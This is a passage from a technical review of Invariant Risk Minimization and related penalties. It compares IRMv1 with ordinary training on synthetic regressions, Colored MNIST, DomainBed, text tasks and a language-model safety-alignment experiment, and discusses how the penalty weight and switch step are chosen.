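This agreement deserves moderate weight. The theory predicts a critical strength for second-order penalties, which an experiment could contradict, but for IRMv1 it predicts only that paths "may" be non-monotonic, which is hard to refute.

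The most realistic test used MNIST digits with a bright marker in one corner as the shortcut. As in Colored MNIST, the label was wrong for 25% of the digits. The correlation between marker and label was about 0.70 in training, varying slightly across four environments, and −0.70 in the test environments. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the output reacted to the marker and how well the model still recognized digits. They measured digit recognition by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

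In one version, all four environments contained the same digit images with the same label errors, so only the marker differed. Several penalties then had a range of weights that removed the model's reaction to the marker while preserving digit recognition. With V-REx at a weight of 30,000, the reaction to the marker fell to 0.6% of its original size, digit AUC stayed at 0.974, and AUC in the test environments rose from 0.215 to 0.735. IRMv1 began to damage digit recognition at lower weights than the successful methods did.

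In the other version, the environments contained different but closely matched digits, and each had about a quarter as many images. For all the successful methods, removing the marker then overlapped more with losing the digits. V-REx at a weight of 1,000 reached a test AUC of only 0.545.

The design put IRMv1 at a disadvantage because its penalty responds to differences in the correlation between marker and label, and that correlation had a variance of only 0.0009 across environments, against 0.01 for colour in Colored MNIST. The marker's average frequency varied more, with a variance of 0.01, and methods that compare the environments' average features can use that difference directly. The result shows that IRMv1 needs substantial variation in the shortcut's strength, but it is weaker evidence about how IRMv1 ranks among methods.

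Wang and colleagues used no switch for any of these paths, so every run started from a fresh model with the full penalty. As the colour example shows, this can lead to a different minimum from the one a late switch would reach. Repeating the MNIST test with 200 or 500 steps of ordinary training first would show how much of the early damage comes from the penalty and how much from the missing schedule.

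They also measured how fast training settles. In the two-parameter model, they moved the parameters slightly away from the solution and counted the steps needed to remove 90% of the displacement. For second-order penalties, the count rose steeply near the critical strength because the objective becomes flat there. For IRMv1, the count peaked at a finite value at intermediate strengths, where the negative sixth-order term flattens the minimum. A fixed number of steps can therefore be enough at small and large λ but too few in between.

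### Choosing λ and the switch step without a test environment

Someone who applies the method can't look at the test environment, but much of the early evidence came from experiments that used it. The researcher who ran the replication stopped training when accuracy was acceptable in all environments, including the test environment, admitted that this was bad practice, and could find no principled alternative. In their table, Krueger and colleagues struck through the Colored MNIST accuracies obtained by tuning on the test set, including the 66.9% for IRMv1.

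The most common alternative is to hold back some data from the training environments and choose the settings with the best accuracy on it. On Colored MNIST, a model that follows colour is right for 85% of the held-back images and a model that follows shape for 75%, so this method favours values of λ that leave the model relying on colour, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

For each trial, DomainBed draws λ between 0.1 and 100,000 and the switch step between 1 and 10,000, both uniformly on a logarithmic scale. One sixth of the draws have λ below 1, so the switch lowers the penalty weight. A standard run has about 5,000 steps, so 7.5% of draws put the switch after the end of training. About 23% of trials meet at least one of these conditions and are practically ordinary training. With the usual 20 trials, the chance of at least one such trial exceeds 99%, and selection on held-back training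 data will tend to favour it. A reported tie between IRMv1 and ordinary training may therefore mean only that a trial of this kind was selected.

A second approach is to tune on one task and keep the settings for another. Krueger and colleagues did this for simulated robots. On a pole swing-up task, they tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and switch steps of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. They chose a weight of 1 and a switch at step 10,000, then used these settings for two other tasks. For image recognition, they tuned on VLCS, using its test results, and applied the settings to PACS. The chosen weight was 0.1, about a millionth of the value used for Colored MNIST. Since λ depends on the scale of the loss and on how much the shortcut varies, there is little reason to expect a value to carry over between very different tasks.

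Holding out an entire environment is the soundest option. In their synthetic regressions, Arjovsky and colleagues used one of three environments to choose λ. Krueger and colleagues treated each year of company data from 2014 to 2018 as an environment. They trained on three years, used a fourth to decide when to stop, and tested on the fifth. They raised the penalty's relative weight after 1,000 of at most 9,000 steps by multiplying the ordinary loss by 0.0001, which has the same effect as dividing it by a weight of 10,000.

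IRMv1 needs at least two environments for training, so a separate validation environment and a test environment bring the minimum to four, according to the replication. Colored MNIST has only three.

The held-out environment also has to differ enough from the others. In a validation environment where colour is right with probability $p$, the model that adds the colour and shape logits after ordinary training has a cross-entropy of about $1.52 - 1.37p$, while the shape-only model has 0.562. The shape-only model has the lower cross-entropy only if $p$ is below 70%, and the higher accuracy only if $p$ is below 75%. Validation on a third environment where colour is right 85% of the time would therefore still select the model that uses the colour shortcut.

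Reporting only the best run can also hide how rarely a method works. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between the training environments. For each degree of difference, they drew 340 random combinations of settings and counted how many beat 50% accuracy in the test environment. Where the training environments overlapped least, no combination did so with IRMv1, while 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% did with V-REx in the three variants.

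## Comparative tests: the penalty against ordinary training

### Synthetic regressions with known coefficients

Synthetic data allow the most controlled comparison, because the experimenter knows the right coefficients. Arjovsky and colleagues enlarged the two-input regression to ten stable inputs and ten shortcuts, and randomly drew the weights that generate the data. They used eight set-ups, covering every combination of three choices: whether hidden variables influence both the inputs and the target or are absent, whether the noise that changes between environments is in the target or in the shortcuts, and whether the learner sees the inputs themselves or a rotated mixture of them. Each set-up had three environments, with noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 5.

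IRMv1 estimated the coefficients more accurately than ordinary training in all eight set-ups, in most of them by orders of magnitude. It also beat invariant causal prediction, an older method that looks for a subset of inputs whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. That method rejected most inputs, so it excluded the shortcuts but also many of the stable inputs.

The models are linear and the error is measurable in the coefficients, so architecture can't explain the difference. Tuning might explain part of it, since IRMv1's λ was chosen using the third environment and ordinary training had no comparable setting to choose. The advantage also depends on the scale of the data, as Xiao and Madhyastha found that it reversed when they generated the data with smaller weights.

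### Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, but its relation to the label reverses in the test environment.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

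IRMv1 closes about 89% of the gap in test accuracy between ordinary training and a model given no colour information. Its accuracy also varies more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for ordinary training.

Both results come from the same kind of network trained on the same images, so the difference comes from the penalty together with its schedule and tuning. The tuning relied on the test environment, so 66.9% measures what the penalty can do when someone already knows which λ works. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a method that makes the features of each class look alike across environments could in principle do as well as IRMv1 on this task, because the mix of digits is the same in every environment.

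### How much the environments have to differ

Choe and colleagues varied the gap between the two training environments in how often colour predicted the label, while keeping the average at 80%. IRMv1 beat ordinary training as soon as the environments differed at all, and it was better than chance once the gap reached 5 percentage points. At larger gaps, its accuracy approached the 70.6% of a model trained on grey images.

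The penalty grows with the square of the gap. For a model that uses only colour, the scalar derivatives are about ±0.69 times the gap, so a gap of 0.05 gives a penalty of only 0.0012. Still, a λ of about 52 is enough to make the shape-only model better than the colour-only one, and the training script for this task uses a weight in the tens of thousands. Poor results at small gaps therefore probably have other causes. The network can memorize its images, and it can mix colour with shape, which lowers the penalty further.

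In a second experiment, the reliability of shape also differed between environments. Real data are probably like this, since few relations are exactly stable. With a difference of 5 points in the rate of wrong labels, IRMv1 still reached 70.4% accuracy, more than the 66.2% it reached with no difference. As the difference grew further, accuracy fell almost smoothly towards that of ordinary training. It fell past 50% when shape and colour varied by 10 points each.

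Choe and colleagues suggest that at this point the model either discards both features or weighs them equally. The first seems more likely, because a model that gave shape and colour equal weight, and guessed when they disagreed, would classify only about 42.5% of the test images correctly.

These experiments vary one property of the data at a time and hold the rest fixed, so they are good evidence that IRMv1 responds to differences in a feature's reliability. They provide little evidence about how large such differences are in naturally occurring data.

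### When the two methods should tie

Theory predicts that the penalty will often make no difference. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of change between environments. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the average label for a given input stays the same. The other kind involves shortcuts that are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it, so the average label for a given input changes too.

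Under covariate shift, the predictor with the lowest risk is the average label given the whole input, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. This $f$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[f(f - Y)] = 0$ in every environment, so its penalty is zero. With enough data, ordinary training and IRMv1 both learn it.

They need similar amounts of data to get there. Let $L$ bound the loss and $L'$ the scalar derivative on a single example, and let the learner choose from a finite set $H$ of predictors. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with probability $1 - \delta$, ordinary training needs at most

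$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

examples. For a version of IRMv1 that allows a total penalty of up to $\varepsilon$, the bound is the larger of

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|H|}{\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The second expression does not depend on the number of predictors, so the first dominates when $H$ is large. The first expression is almost the same as the bound for ordinary training.

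With the other kind of shortcut, ordinary training stays wrong no matter how much data it gets. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the penalized version comes within a squared distance $\varepsilon$ of the right coefficients after about $(16L'^4/\varepsilon^2)\log(2|H|/\delta)$ examples. The number of environments has to grow with the number of inputs $n$, or with $n^p$ if the target is a polynomial of degree $p$.

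They tested the distinction on four versions of Colored MNIST that differ in how colour comes to be correlated with the label. These are the error rates in the test environment, with ordinary training first and IRMv1 second:

| Source of the correlation | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of images (covariate shift) | 23.9% / 28.9% | 15.8% / 14.8% | 8.2% / 9.6% |
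| Colour depends on the label (the original task) | 75.2% / 74.9% | 74.7% / 60.4% | 72.0% / 32.8% |
| Colour and label share a hidden cause | 67.9% / 67.6% | 66.9% / 59.3% | 67.6% / 44.9% |
| Mixture of the last two | 62.9% / 61.1% | 62.1% / 51.5% | 59.7% / 32.8% |

The pattern matches the theory, though with a hidden common cause, a model that ignores its input has an error of 50%, so most of the improvement from 67.6% to 44.9% could come from no longer using the shortcut, without learning much else. With 5,000 images, the penalty barely helped in any version, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that IRMv1 fails when the network can memorize its data.

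The experimenters chose λ by accuracy on held-back training images, which normally favours models that use the shortcut. This did less harm here because the smallest λ they tried was 10,000, so they could not select a practically unpenalized model. In choosing that range, they had already assumed that the penalty should matter, and someone with a new data set would have to make the same assumption without evidence.

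### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports the best-known comparison on more realistic images. Both researchers had co-written the original IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to be unfair to it. They compared nine methods on seven image collections, two of them based on MNIST, using each environment in turn as the test environment. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

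Three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations gave different results. (In the table, ordinary training is again first and IRMv1 second.)

| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the training environments | 52.0% / 51.8% | 67.0% / 66.0% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% / 36.3% | 63.8% / 62.9% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% / 70.2% | 68.9% / 69.2% |

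No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any of the rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute their strong baseline to a larger network (ResNet-50), data augmentation and careful tuning. They don't conclude that the other methods can never help.

The Colored MNIST column shows how much the scores depend on the rule for choosing settings. Each score is an average over three test environments. When the environment with reversed colours is in the training data, colour predicts the label correctly only about half the time, so even ordinary training learns shape and scores up to 75%. When that environment is used for testing, a model that relies on colour scores 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53, close to the 52% that both methods reached with the first rule. Choosing settings on the test environment raised IRMv1 to 70.2%, so the 20 trials included models that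 mostly ignored colour, but the first rule did not select them.

The second rule should suit IRMv1 better, because it rewards performance in an unfamiliar environment. But on Colored MNIST it leaves only one environment for training, so there is no other environment to compare it with.

IRMv1's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Without that data set, the averages are 70.7% for ordinary training and 69.0% for IRMv1. In the first row, most of IRMv1's deficit comes from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other images in 345 classes, where IRMv1 scored 35.7% and ordinary training scored 41.2%.

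Ahuja and colleagues offer two explanations for why the penalty didn't help on the other image collections. First, people labelled the pictures by looking at them, so the average label for a given picture is probably about the same in every environment, which is covariate shift. Second, the environments may have too little in common. If photographs and sketches produce features in different regions of feature space, comparing them reveals little about which features are stable.

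Under the second explanation, a flexible network can recognize from a picture's style which environment it comes from. It can then learn one rule for photographs and another for sketches, each with its own shortcuts and the right level of confidence. The scalar derivative, and therefore the penalty, is then zero in both environments, although the network still relies on shortcuts.

DomainBed is thus good evidence about how much adding IRMv1 helps a well-tuned image classifier when image style changes, but weaker evidence about how much it helps when the strength of a shortcut varies. The augmentation also changed colours at random and turned some images grey, which may have removed some shortcuts before the penalty could act on them.

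### Newer scores on the same image collections

In most later tables, IRMv1 does not beat ordinary training on these images, but the size of the gap varies. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports averages of 59.8% for ordinary training and 52.2% for IRM over four collections, both with ResNet-50 and with settings chosen on held-back training data. On the same four collections, the DomainBed scores from 2020 average 60.4% for ordinary training and 58.7% for IRM. IRM's average is therefore 6.5 points lower in the later study, while ordinary training's is only 0.6 points lower. Since the method is nominally the same, the likely causes are tuning and implementation, so the 7.6-point gap in the 2026 table is weak evidence of a defect in the penalty.

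*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) found near ties between the penalty and ordinary training. It used a ResNet-18 and apparently froze the pretrained part in the main comparison.

| Image collection | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| Office-Home | 56.5% | 56.1% |

On the four PACS environments, the two methods never differ by more than 0.2 points, so the penalty may hardly have affected training. When the experimenters retrained the whole network and tested it on photographs, the methods scored 95.1% and 95.2%. They note that the network's pretraining images resemble these photographs, so any training objective can make little difference. Comparison with DomainBed, where both methods reached 84–86% on PACS, shows that the choice of network and how much of it to train matter far more than the penalty.

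*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists average accuracies of 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM across five datasets. These figures seem to come from the 2021 conference version of the DomainBed study, so they should not count as a separate replication.

### Extrapolated environments and total variation

If the training environments are too similar, one remedy is to exaggerate the differences between them. Yoshida and Slavakis do this without creating any new data. For each environment they compute $J_e = \mathbb{E}[d_i^2]$, where $d_i$ is again the scalar derivative for a single example, and combine the results with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. The penalty is the largest value that any allowed combination can reach. With $m$ environments and a smallest allowed weight $\alpha_{\min}$, it equals

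$$(1 - m\,\alpha_{\min})\max_e J_e + \alpha_{\min}\sum_e J_e.$$

For two environments and $\alpha_{\min} = -1$, this is twice the larger $J_e$, minus the smaller one, as if there were a third environment worse than both. A second version of the method adds the variance of $J_e$ across environments to the sum of the $J_e$ values.

Both versions square each example's derivative before averaging, whereas IRMv1 averages before squaring. This makes $J_e$ linear in the data distribution, which the extrapolation requires, but it also adds the variance term from the section on minibatches. In the running example, that term is much larger for the right rule than for the compromise that ordinary training finds. Extrapolation does not change which is larger, so the new penalty favours the shortcut on this example.

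Their own synthetic regressions, with five stable inputs and five shortcut inputs, gave better results. The table shows the mean squared error in the coefficients of the stable inputs, which should each be 1.

| Noise scales of the two environments | IRMv1 | Extrapolated, largest combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487 | 0.218 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798 | 0.222 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418 | 1.006 |

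Setting all the coefficients to zero would give an error of 1, so when the environments are most alike, neither method recovers the stable coefficients better than a model that ignores the stable inputs.

They also trained a ResNet-18 on four image tasks:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% |
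| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% | 68.2% |
| Extrapolated, with variance | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Extrapolated, largest combination | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% | 68.0% |

IRMv1's lead of almost 20 points in the average comes from the two tasks with artificial colours. It is 1.2 points behind on PACS and 0.7 points ahead on VLCS. Calibration error follows the same pattern, falling from 57.9% to 10.4% with IRMv1 on Colored MNIST but rising slightly on PACS and VLCS. The same network architecture does well or badly depending on the kind of shift, which supports the distinction Ahuja and colleagues draw.

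Extrapolation clearly helps only on Colored MNIST, where the variance version adds 3.4 points. The version that uses the largest combination did better in the regressions and with a small network. Yoshida and Slavakis suggest that in larger networks the environment with the largest $J_e$ changes often and abruptly, which makes training unstable.

Lai and Wang (2024) change the penalty in another way. They interpret the squared gradient as a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain, widely used to remove noise from images. In image processing, penalizing the absolute size of the gradient preserves sharp edges that a squared penalty would blur, and they propose the same change for IRM. A follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), reports that the absolute version performs better but may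 still fail when the training environments are not diverse enough. It therefore makes the penalty weight depend on the features and trains the two against each other. Changing the shape of the penalty does not supply missing differences between environments, so this approach and extrapolation address different parts of the problem.

### Text and large pretrained models

Choe and colleagues built a text counterpart to Colored MNIST from sentences in film reviews. They ended most positive sentences with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark, using the same percentages as for colour. Their simple classifier averaged word vectors and ignored word order. With the punctuation reversed at test time, ordinary training scored 30.4% and IRMv1 61.4%, against 61.5% for a model trained without the added marks. The penalty recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but even the model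 trained without the marks scored only about 9 points above the 52.2% from always guessing the more common class. Each test set also had only about 290 sentences.

Grunenwald and colleagues report a more informative comparison from November 2026. In their ActorCorr task, the shortcut is a cue about actors. They tested each model on text with no cue, with a cue that agrees with the label, and with a cue that contradicts it.

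| Test condition | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The penalty reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst conditions from 29.6 points to 5.5, but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on text without the cue. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the data the model will be used on. If every text contains the cue, IRM is more accurate than ordinary training only when the cue is misleading in more than about 60% of cases. An average over the three conditions would hide most of this, because the gains of ordinary training in one condition offset its losses in another.

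Weaker penalties had smaller effects. Accuracy was lower on text with a misleading cue than on text without the cue, by 18.6 points with ordinary training, 14.6 at λ = 10 and 12.0 at λ = 25. This gradual response makes it more likely that the penalty itself caused the change.

Tests of IRMv1 on large generative language models are scarce. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, write that researchers designed IRM and related methods mainly for classifying images or tables, and that nobody had adapted them to text generation with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small number of added parameters. Other recent work uses the idea but doesn't test the penalty on its own. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses the exact IRM problem to interpret why training on varied examples of wrong reasoning helps a language model, treating each type of error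 as an environment. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) uses IRMv1 as background for a method of correcting models that handle both text and images.

The nearest large-scale experiment tests V-REx, which penalizes differences in risk between environments. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-14B by reinforcement learning on safety, moral and mathematical tasks, with different wordings and formats of the same request as the environments. They counted a group of wordings as correct only if the model handled all of them correctly. Adding V-REx to one standard training method lowered this score from 71.2% to 35.4% on safety and from 34.3% to 7.2% on moral questions, but only from 64.6% to 60.7% on mathematics. They explain the drops by arguing that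 a model can equalize its risks by getting worse at the easier format.

This result does not carry over directly to IRMv1, which does not require equal risks. In the running example, "predict $X_1$" has risks of 5 and 10, so V-REx penalizes it, but its IRMv1 penalty is zero. IRMv1 instead risks the collapse towards small outputs described earlier. In a language model, the dummy classifier would multiply the logits of every possible next token, and shrinking them would make the model's word choice more random. A direct test would have to measure this randomness as well as accuracy, and compare several values of λ with equally well-tuned training without the penalty.
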